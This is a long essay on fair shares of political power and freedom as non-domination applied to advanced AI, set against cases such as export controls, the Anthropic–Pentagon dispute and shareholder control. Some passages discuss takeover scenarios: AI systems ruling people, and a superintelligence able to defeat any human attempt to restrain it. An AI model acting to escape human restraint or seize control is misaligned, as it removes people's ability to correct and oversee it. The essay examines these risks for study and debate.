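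Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow a data centre. It would benefit 60 of them by 1 unit each through lower taxes, and harm the 40 who live beside it by 3 units each. The data centre wins by 60 to 40 if votes are equal, but loses by 120 to 60 if votes are proportional to stakes. The weighted vote gives the result with the better total effect, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that it always does if everyone votes in their own interest. The weights can also count gains to badly off people for more.

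Weighted votes also prevent the voting cycles that let whoever sets the agenda choose the winner. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla, with the same preferences as before, value the three policies as follows.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In each ballot, a person's number of votes equals the difference in value to her between the two policies. Between A and B, Ann has 5 votes, Ben 2 and Carla 1, and A wins by 6 to 2. A also beats C by 10 to 2, and B beats C by 6 to 2. An AI system that set the order of voting could therefore no longer make B or C win by choosing which pair came first.

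The main difficulty is that someone has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how large people's stakes are without knowing which option they prefer. They also think that stakes in general elections are similar enough to justify equal votes. Their reply is convincing for a decision about a village road, but less so for decisions about advanced AI. People who disagree about whether AI will end most paid work will disagree just as much about how to weight each person's vote, and whoever set those weights would have a great deal of power.

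In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also support weighted votes but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version. They would weight a person's vote in each decision by how much that decision affects her, regardless of her weight in other decisions.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give experts extra votes, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. Experts may still persuade voters by giving reasons that the voters accept after thinking them over. Power gained through threats, bribes or manipulation counts against a person's fair share of influence. An AI company that used its chatbot to manipulate voters would therefore have too much power, even if it had no votes.

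### Whatever gives the best results

Arneson thinks that a political system is a tool and that people should have whatever share of power leads to the best results, judged impartially. He imagines five people who are high on a steep mountain and have to rope together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers with good records as guides, and two have never climbed. The beginners ask for an equal vote, since the route affects all five equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, who refuse because worse decisions would endanger everyone. He would say the same if the descent took the rest of their lives. Distributing power in proportion to stakes would instead give all five an equal vote, because they are all risking their lives.

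According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson argues more generally that political power is power over other people, and that only protecting those people's interests or rights can justify it. On this view, no one can claim a share of power for her own sake.

Leaving decisions to the most competent is harder in politics than in the mountain example. Everyone can see which climbers are competent, and the rope gives those climbers a strong reason to keep the others safe, whereas rulers can be hard to judge and may not suffer from their own mistakes. Any test of competence is also likely to favour people from similar backgrounds, who may share the same biases. People without a vote don't usually fare well either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that African Americans secured many more public benefits after they regained the vote in 1965.

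Arneson can accept all this as evidence that democracy usually gives better results. But if AI systems governed better than any feasible alternative, his principle would favour AI rule, and he could not object just because people had lost their say.

### Who gets a share

Fair shares of influence depend on who is entitled to a share. *Democracy*, an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, separates the question of which members of a political unit may take part from the questions of whether outsiders may and where the unit's boundaries should lie. A translator in Nairobi could lose her work because of a model developed in California. She is an outsider to American elections, but she would be a member of any worldwide political unit that governed AI.

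Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this would in principle mean giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Who is affected depends on the available options, which depend on who sets the agenda. To avoid leaving anyone out, we would have to include everyone whom any possible option might affect.

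Proportional votes make this less extreme, because someone with a tiny stake gets a tiny vote. They would still transfer a lot of power away from countries with leading AI companies. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a decision about AI affected everyone equally, they would have about 4% of the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think so many issues have worldwide consequences that we need some kind of world government. Arneson would want to know first whether it would govern well.

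Future generations cannot vote, although they may have the most at stake if AI systems hold civilisation to goals chosen now. If 100 billion people were still to be born, each with the same stake as someone alive today, the present 8 billion would deserve only about 7% of the votes. Copied digital minds, if they had votes, could add still more voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees use the share of anyone who cannot represent herself, and they favour making the whole electorate the trustee for future people. But if every voter receives the same number of extra votes, those votes can change an election's result only if some people cast them differently from their own, so future generations would still depend on the goodwill of the living.

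### Equal shares of very little

The principles mostly agree about owner rule but disagree about paper control.

| Principle | Owner rule | Paper control |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say (Christiano) | Fails | Equal in form, but people can see that their say changes little |
| Equal chance of influence (Rawls) | Fails, because wealth decides who has influence | Met, at a very low level |
| No inferiors (Kolodny) | Fails | Met, if no person controls the systems |
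| Proportion to stakes (Brighouse and Fleurbaey) | Fails | Fails if stakes differ; otherwise met, at a very low level |
| Best results (Arneson) | Depends on how the owners rule | Depends on what the systems do |

The owners might reply that they have more at stake than anyone else. Even if each had a thousand times as much at stake as an ordinary person, the thousand owners together would deserve only about 0.01% of the votes. Arneson's verdict depends on the owners' competence and motives, and perhaps on how diverse their values are.

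Paper control is harder to criticise, because most of these principles compare people with one another and everyone under paper control has the same influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey begin to answer this when they remark that a system can respect everyone equally but not very much. Kolodny could object if the AI systems counted as superiors. A random process does not count as a superior, and it is unclear whether an AI system is more like a ruler or a random process.

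Paper control is a problem because even a large majority can change very little, not because each person's share of influence is small, which would be true in any worldwide democracy. A principle of fair shares therefore needs a separate requirement that people together can change what the AI systems do.

### Shares of income and shares of decisions

Many proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would share its income without sharing decisions about it. This might be enough on Dworkin's view that if everyone had a fair share of resources, equality would give nobody a further claim to political power. But people would receive this income only as long as those who controlled it chose to keep paying it.

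Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, reducing it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Because Alaskans could vote, they were able to respond in 2018 by electing a governor who promised full payments, although legislators have still paid less than the old formula would have given in most years. People who received a dividend from AI companies but had no say in government would lack even this limited means of responding to a cut.

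OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an AI dividend in 2021. Large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every American adult would receive some of both. No country has adopted the plan. Altman also helped fund an experiment that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. The experiment provides no evidence about who should control AI, because it only tested what people do with cash.

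In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. This would be more than an income, because a person could direct an AI system towards her own goals. She would still have no say over how the model behaves or what its developer builds next, and people who sold their shares would be left with only money. Existing programmes are much more limited. The US government's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives computing time to selected researchers and teachers rather than to every citizen.

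Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people a share in making political decisions, or at least in advising on them. Organisers choose members by lot, which gives everyone an equal chance of a place, and the members hear evidence before they make recommendations. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 people to discuss AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU, but their recommendations were not binding. Ireland's assembly on abortion had far more effect, because its recommendations led to a referendum in 2018 in which 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

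AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained a model on the results, and it showed less social bias than a comparison model while performing about as well on other tests. Anthropic later took a principle about disability from this exercise and added it to the rules for its Claude models. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries in 2025 and changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour in response.

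These exercises gave the public some influence, since the rules would have been different without them. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The public had no say over whether to build the next model, how fast to develop it or who could buy it.

### Whether public preferences still steer events

One piece of evidence on how much public opinion affects the development of AI in the United States is a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

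Government policy did not match these views. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Voters had no obvious way to change the policy, since 39% trusted neither party to do a good job and those who preferred one party were almost evenly split.

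The poll is good evidence that most Americans wanted slower development and did not get it, but weaker evidence that their opinions had no effect. To measure that effect, we would have to know what would have happened if most people had wanted AI to go faster. Perhaps companies and officials would then have taken even fewer precautions. People who agree that development is too fast may also disagree about whether to pause it, tax it or only regulate it, and some might change their minds if slowing down meant falling behind China.

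The second piece of evidence comes from the elections of 3 November, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the industry lost all but one. Unlike poll answers, these votes could change what companies were allowed to build, so they are evidence that people, at least in these places, had some effective control over the physical expansion of AI.

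The votes are weaker evidence about whether people can control AI itself. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and many of the same voters might have objected to a steelworks. The towns were also unrepresentative of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. A company that cannot build in one town may build in another and run the same AI systems there.

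Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, the local votes were a good way to decide about noise, water and electricity bills, because nearby residents have the most at stake, but a poor way to decide how fast AI should develop, because that affects billions of people who had no vote.

Local opposition can still affect national policy. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how candidates in Texas campaigned on data centres and won. The new senator, James Talarico, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Data centres may not have decided the election, however, and the winners may not keep their promises.

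The towns had leverage because AI companies need land, electricity and permits, and that leverage does not depend on anyone's labour. One town can usually only send a project elsewhere. If most towns refused, companies would have to offer better terms, build abroad, or persuade a state or national government to overrule the towns.

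## Freedom as non-domination and dependence on other people's AI

If a state government could overrule a town's vote against a data centre but does not, the town gets its way only because the state lets it. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around relationships of this kind. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never punishes her or gives her orders, and lets her live as she likes. Pettit thinks she is not free, because her master could start interfering at any time and she could do nothing to stop him. She would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with a person.

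### What domination is and what ends it

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) sets out the three conditions for domination that Pettit gave in 1997. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere as it pleases, without having to consider what the affected people want or think, so it need not be random or foolish. Pettit later described arbitrary interference as interference that the person subject to it does not control. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) recalls Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider holds the reins.

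Domination in this sense includes unused power, which Bales mostly sets aside. It also comes in degrees, so a landlord who can evict a tenant tonight dominates her more than one who must give six months' notice.

Some kinds of power do not dominate anyone. A tax office can take a citizen's money, but only under a law that she and other voters can change, and she can appeal if the bill is wrong. Her protection has three parts:

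- Law limits what the powerful may do, as abolition did when it made slaveholding a crime.
- Contestation lets people challenge a decision before someone who can reverse it.
- Shared control gives the people affected a part in directing the power, for example through elections.

Kindness is not on the list because kind people can change their minds. Pettit also offers a rough check, the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

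### A person and a company's AI

If a freelance translator does all her work with one company's AI assistant, the company can raise the price, withdraw the model she relies on, change what the assistant will translate, or close her account. These powers would matter little if she could switch to an equally good rival in an afternoon. They would also be less arbitrary if the company had to warn her of changes and an independent body could hear her appeal. Without any of these protections, the company dominates her, even if it never does anything she dislikes.

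Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that digital advertising and social media algorithms already threaten this kind of freedom, which he describes as freedom from unaccountable power. An assistant that people consult about jobs, illnesses and elections would let its owner interfere in many more choices.

The company's power can grow without any change in its behaviour. Stead and Hobbs use "technological dependency" to describe a society that cannot function without AI or no longer has alternatives to it. If all the translator's clients came to require files that only one assistant could produce, she would lose the option of leaving, even though her contract stayed the same.

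### Countries that depend on American chips

Few companies make the hardware that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A government that can regulate these companies has power over everyone who needs their products.

The United States already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies based in China, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department, restricts these rentals. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a lot of computing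 power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. Officials decide applications case by case.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian-owned data centre in São Paulo therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned one can get without a licence. The Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

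The affected companies have little recourse. They can apply for a licence, and they can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the government published it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The 2018 law behind American export controls exempts these controls from most ordinary court review. Foreign governments can protest, and this sometimes seems to help. In May 2025, amid objections from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce an earlier licensing system that would have covered the whole world. But the allies had no right to that result, and the next administration could decide otherwise.

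One could fairly say that the United States interferes with no one when it refuses to sell new chips, since it is only declining to sell its own products. But the rule also covers chips that foreign companies already own. A Malaysian company that bought its chips two years ago now needs American permission to rent a large number of them to a Chinese customer. On Pettit's account, the American government dominates that company in this respect, even if officials approve every application.

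The bureau wants to stop foreign companies from training models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This may justify the rule, but it does not give the Malaysian company any control over how officials apply it. China is in a stronger position because it can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Pettit considered reducing domination by giving both sides the means to defend themselves, but he preferred laws that bind both, since two parties who can hurt each other may both live in fear. No court has the authority to hold the United States and China to such laws.

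### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), each side feared the other's power. Anthropic supplied Claude for national security work, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused on 26 February. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

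A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary.

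The department's argument resembles Pettit's. The law it used defines a supply chain risk by what somebody "may" do to a system, so the government need not wait for a supplier to do it. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the government in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On Pettit's theory, good motives would not make it safe for the department to depend on a supplier or for a Secretary to have unchecked power over suppliers.

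Both sides had ways to protect themselves. The department could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic could sell to other customers, and it had legal rights that the Malaysian company lacks. The Secretary had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and he had to give the company notice and a chance to respond, though the law lets him do this afterwards in an emergency. The company could then challenge him in court. It won a separate case in California, where a judge found a parallel designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 13 October it asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case there. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree.

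These rights made the Secretary's power less arbitrary, but they worked slowly. By the time the appeals court ruled, the removal order was more than six months old.

The dispute also affected people who were not part of it. Anthropic's contract protected Americans worried about mass surveillance, but the company could have dropped the prohibition whenever it liked, so these Americans depended on its goodwill, much as the slave depends on her master's.

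### Humanity and a friendly superintelligence

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to this lucky outcome. He supposes that researchers succeed in building a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything, and that it is friendly, meaning well disposed towards humanity. Slightly condensed from Luck's reconstruction, his argument runs as follows:

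1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Sparrow defends the fourth premise against several replies. An AI that interfered only for people's own good would be a benevolent dictator. If it first asked people what they wanted, they would still need some way to stop it if it ignored the answer. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence usually assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

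Designers might instead make the AI incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that a system with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's more serious objection is that if designers permanently fixed the AI's idea of human interests, nobody could correct that idea when it turned out to be wrong.

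Bales also raises the possibility that AI systems could build institutions that limit their own power over humans, perhaps because systems that cared about people wanted protection against systems that did not. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for a single system or a united group. If many independent systems check one another, people might have some protection, though they would need a way to call on it themselves.

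Luck spends most of his paper testing whether Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate people also apply to God. He finds that they do, because even a perfectly good God could interfere at will. The same argument would therefore show that people should not want God to exist. This conclusion will trouble believers, but others can accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God.

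Luck then questions the first premise with a more persuasive example. He imagines a distant future in which technology has made people decadent, and they decide to wipe out alien civilisations that might threaten their life of luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it. Luck thinks an AI that could act against those interests, and so would stop them, is clearly better. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which allows the right kind of agent to dominate them for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them.

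The alien example shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom. It does not justify giving an AI unlimited power over people's own lives, because a narrow power to stop attacks on others would be enough. Children are also a poor model, since they grow up and leave home. Luck's "right kind of agent" is easy to describe but hard to identify, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be one.

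Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets. His argument therefore gives a strong reason against building such a system, but sufficient benefits could outweigh it.

### Whether an AI system can dominate anyone

Premise 3 needs a qualification, because Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate. A glacier may threaten a village, but it does not dominate the villagers. A company can dominate people, since it can meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. An AI system could meet them too, whether or not it is conscious.

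As long as a company can retrain or switch off its AI system, the company is a more important source of power than the system. The appeals court treated the restrictions that stopped Claude from doing government work as Anthropic's own. A system that nobody could alter or stop might itself dominate people if it were an agent. If it were not an agent, people would be as helpless as the villagers below the glacier, but their complaint would not be about domination.

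### Probable interference

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that the example of the kindly master reveals a flaw in the ordinary view of freedom as non-interference. They argue that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her. The slave can criticise her master or avoid punishment, but she may not be able to do both. The more likely he is to punish her, the less free she is. If there is no chance that he will ever interfere, his power does not make her less free.

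Pettit answers that this lets people free themselves by flattery. If the slave charms her master into leaving her alone, he is unlikely to interfere, yet she is still at his mercy. Carter and Kramer can reply that she has lost the option of doing as she likes without flattering him. This reply covers a slave who must keep up the charm, but the two sides still disagree about power that nobody would ever use. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule a community but has no wish to, and prefers to live alone in the hills. He thinks the giant leaves everyone as free as before.

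A friendly AI would resemble the giant only if its goodwill were almost certain to last. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of turning against people each year. It would then have about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and a 63% chance within a thousand years. Carter and Kramer would count that risk as a serious threat to freedom too. So the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because nobody knows how to make the yearly risk negligible for ever.

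### Simpson's impossibility objection

In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson argued that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. To stop the powerful from dominating a person, the rest of the population must be strong enough to restrain them, but a population that strong could also turn on her. Its members may have no intention of doing so, but Pettit cannot appeal to that, since he says that a master's good intentions do not make a slave free. If he replies that the population is unlikely to turn on her, he seems to concede that freedom depends on how probable interference is.

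Frank Lovett and Pettit replied in 2018, partly by arguing that people who could form an alliance do not yet have an alliance's power. They would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and overcome the laws and habits that stand in the way, whereas a slave's master can act immediately. This difference is real but one of degree, and it offers little comfort to a minority whose neighbours are already organised.

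If Simpson is right, every possible AI future contains domination, but so does every other society, so domination by an AI would not set those futures apart. One could still compare how much domination each contains. A person is safer with seven billion potential masters who disagree about nearly everything than with one who never needs to consult anybody.

Simpson's argument does not defeat Sparrow's. Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson, if it works, preserves freedom among human beings but does not make a superintelligent AI harmless. A single AI system needs no allies, and thousands of copies of one model might coordinate far more easily than thousands of citizens. The reply would protect people only if power lay with many AI systems that had different goals and could not easily combine.

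### The test cases

Under owner rule, the majority could be healthy, rich and busy with things they enjoy. Suppose the thousand owners give each person an AI system that lets her reach four times as many goals as before. Her power rises by 2 bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure. A 1% chance that the owners will take everything back reduces this gain by only about 0.03 bits, because the measure discounts her chances of reaching her goals according to what the owners are likely to do. For Pettit, freedom depends on what the owners could do, even if they probably won't do it. Nobody else can appeal against their decisions, vote them out or manage without them, so by his standard people are less free than before, even though they can do far more.

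| Case | Who could interfere at will | Who dominates whom |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | The thousand owners | The owners dominate everyone else, however well they treat them |
| Paper control | The AI systems, if they are agents | The systems dominate people; if they are not agents, people lack control but have no master |
| Shrinking share | AI systems, unless law or deterrence stops them | Depends on whether humans can defend their 1% |
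| AI rule | The AI systems, if they are agents | The systems dominate everyone, kindly or not |

Pettit's theory explains what is wrong with generous owners better than an ideal of equal influence does, since people can have less influence than their neighbours without being at their mercy. It has more trouble explaining what is wrong with paper control. If the AI systems in that case are more like a natural force than a master, nobody dominates anybody, yet people still cannot change what happens to them.

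### Open models, exit and public ownership

When a developer publishes an open model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone who downloads them can keep using that version, whatever the developer later decides. This would have removed part of the Department of War's worry, because a supplier cannot secretly alter a copy that the department holds itself. But running a large model takes chips, so users may still depend on a cloud company, a chip maker and the governments that regulate them. Open models also remove a possible check on their users. A police force that runs its own copy can use it to track protesters without any company's permission, which gives the police more power over everyone else.

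A right to leave helps if there is somewhere independent to go. The translator would be safer if she could take her glossaries and past work to a rival assistant, and the threat of losing her might restrain the company even if she stayed. But Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so rival assistants may run on the same company's machines. For a country, leaving could mean building its own chip industry, which takes many years and a lot of money. Humanity as a whole would have nowhere to go under AI rule.

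Public ownership replaces a company's power with a government's. Pettit worried about domination by private parties, which he called dominium, and by the state, which he called imperium. A government that owned its models would not have to negotiate with a supplier who objected to mass surveillance. Citizens might be safer than under private ownership if they could vote that government out and challenge its decisions. They would need at least what the procurement law gave Anthropic: written reasons, a chance to answer them, and a court that could overturn the decision.

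## Ownership without control

If the citizens of a country owned its AI systems together, most would have no part in running them. Shareholders in large companies have been in that position for about a century. They elect the directors, but managers they have never met make the decisions. The corporation is the best-studied arrangement similar to paper control, and it may seem reassuring because shareholders have mostly done well.

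### Berle and Means

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking at the start of 1930. These companies held nearly half of the country's non-banking corporate wealth. Berle and Means tried to establish who could choose most of each company's directors.

| Who had control | Share of the companies | Share of their wealth |
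|---|---|---|
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Owners of a majority | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of a large minority stake | 23% | 14% |
| Whoever held a legal device, such as special voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| Managers | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1% were in receivership. Managers had control where no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, held about a third of 1% of its stock. Before each annual meeting, these managers sent shareholders a form for signing their votes over to a committee the managers had picked. Most shareholders signed it or threw it away, so the managers in effect chose their own successors.

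### Why small shareholders do not monitor

Suppose a company's managers are about to waste $50 million, and a shareholder could stop them by spending $100,000 on research, lawyers and letters to other shareholders. If she owns 0.01% of the company, her share of the savings is $5,000, so she would lose $95,000 by acting. If somebody else pays for the campaign, she gets the $5,000 for nothing. Every small shareholder is in the same position, so nobody acts, even though the campaign would save the shareholders as a group 500 times its cost.

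Economists call this a free-rider problem. It is worse than the problem of the voter whose ballot almost never decides an election, because the shareholder would lose money by acting even if she were certain to win, unless she owned at least 0.2% of the company.

### What keeps managers partly in line

The standard analysis of this problem is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In their account, agency costs include what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the losses that remain despite both. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of a $1 million jet she does not need. If she owns 5%, the jet costs her $50,000 and the other owners pay the rest.

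Paying managers in shares narrows that gap, though it also gives them a reason to inflate the share price. Jensen argued in 1986 that debt helps too, because a company with large interest payments has less cash to waste and lenders can go to court if it misses a payment. But he and Meckling had earlier warned that debt encourages risky bets, because shareholders keep the gains while lenders bear much of the loss.

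Henry Manne argued in a 1965 article that takeovers help protect small shareholders from bad managers. If a company's shares are worth $60 under its present managers and would be worth $100 under better ones, an outsider can buy them at $80, replace the managers and make $20 a share. The small shareholders only have to sell. The threat of a takeover has weakened since the 1980s, when boards began adopting "poison pills", which let the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an unwelcome bidder's stake grows too large.

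Eugene Fama and Jensen (1983) put more weight on boards. They thought a company could safely leave decisions to people who own little of it if one group proposes and carries out decisions and another approves and monitors them. Outside directors, who often have senior jobs elsewhere, have reputations to protect. Their argument is less convincing where managers choose the directors, as Berle and Means had found.

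Courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision, but they do stop managers from taking the company's money. The law also makes companies publish audited accounts. An unhappy shareholder can also sell within seconds without persuading anyone. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which embarrasses managers and attracts takeover bids. But shareholders cannot all sell at once, because every seller needs a buyer.

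### How common dispersed ownership is

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin argued in 1974 that Berle and Means had overstated their case. They had presumed that managers controlled many companies about which they had little information. By Zeitlin's count, their evidence established management control in only 22% of the 200 companies. Families could also hold shares through trusts, banks and other companies, which made their control hard to see.

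Outside the United States and Britain, dispersed ownership is often the exception. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1999) traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. Only 36% of the companies had dispersed owners, meaning that no shareholder held a fifth or more of the votes. Families controlled 30% and governments 18%. All 20 British companies and 16 of the 20 American ones had dispersed owners, but none of the Mexican ones did.

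Shareholder votes in American companies have since become more concentrated, because many people now invest through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. The fund managers vote these shares on behalf of the people whose savings they invest. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, and estimated that this could reach 40% within two decades. In a later paper, they put the share at 24.9% for 2021. BlackRock alone managed about $14 trillion by the end of 2025.

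These firms have little reason to use their votes. If an index fund with 8% of the wasteful company stopped the $50 million mistake, its investors would gain $4 million, and a fund manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $2,000. Still, these firms' votes can be decisive. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board after the three big fund managers backed some of its candidates.

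### Constitutional monarchs

Monarchs are an older example of people who kept their title but lost their power. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud asked how monarchs who began with absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act.

The British Crown lost power mainly because it needed money that only Parliament could raise, so kings came to depend on ministers who could get taxes through Parliament. No monarch has vetoed a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV dismissed his government in 1834, but his new prime minister could not win a majority, and within months the king had to bring back the old government. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her.

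In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him unable to reign and signed the law without him, and parliament restored him about a day later. This was an unusually clear test of nominal control, because the law took effect despite his refusal.

Monarchs who gave up power peacefully often continued to live comfortably. The British royal family receives a grant, £132.1 million in 2025–26, linked to the profits of the Crown Estate, a collection of land and property whose income George III gave up in 1760. But the surviving monarchs are a biased sample, since France and Russia killed theirs. Those who survived also depend on elected politicians, who could cut the grant or abolish the monarchy.

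Occasionally, someone with only a formal title has regained real power. When Spanish officers attempted a coup in 1981, King Juan Carlos ordered commanders to uphold the constitution, then went on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Most of the army obeyed. An equal vote over AI systems might similarly matter in a crisis, but only if the systems carrying out orders treated it as binding.

Duvenaud fears that people who own a machine economy they do not understand would be like a "useless head of state". He thinks they might keep their property, since keeping humans alive would be cheap, but that they would be very vulnerable.

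### Whether shareholders' experience carries over

An optimist could argue that shareholders have prospered for a century without much control, so people with equal votes and shares in AI systems could prosper too, even if their votes changed little.

Shareholders have more power than this argument implies. If nine-tenths of ExxonMobil's shareholders voted to replace its directors, the directors would lose their seats, and managers act with that possibility in mind. This rarely used power is part of what protects passive shareholders, and people who have control only on paper lack it.

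American shares returned roughly 6.5% a year above inflation between 1900 and 2024, and owners have often done well even with few votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares, which usually leaves founders with most of the votes, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping control.

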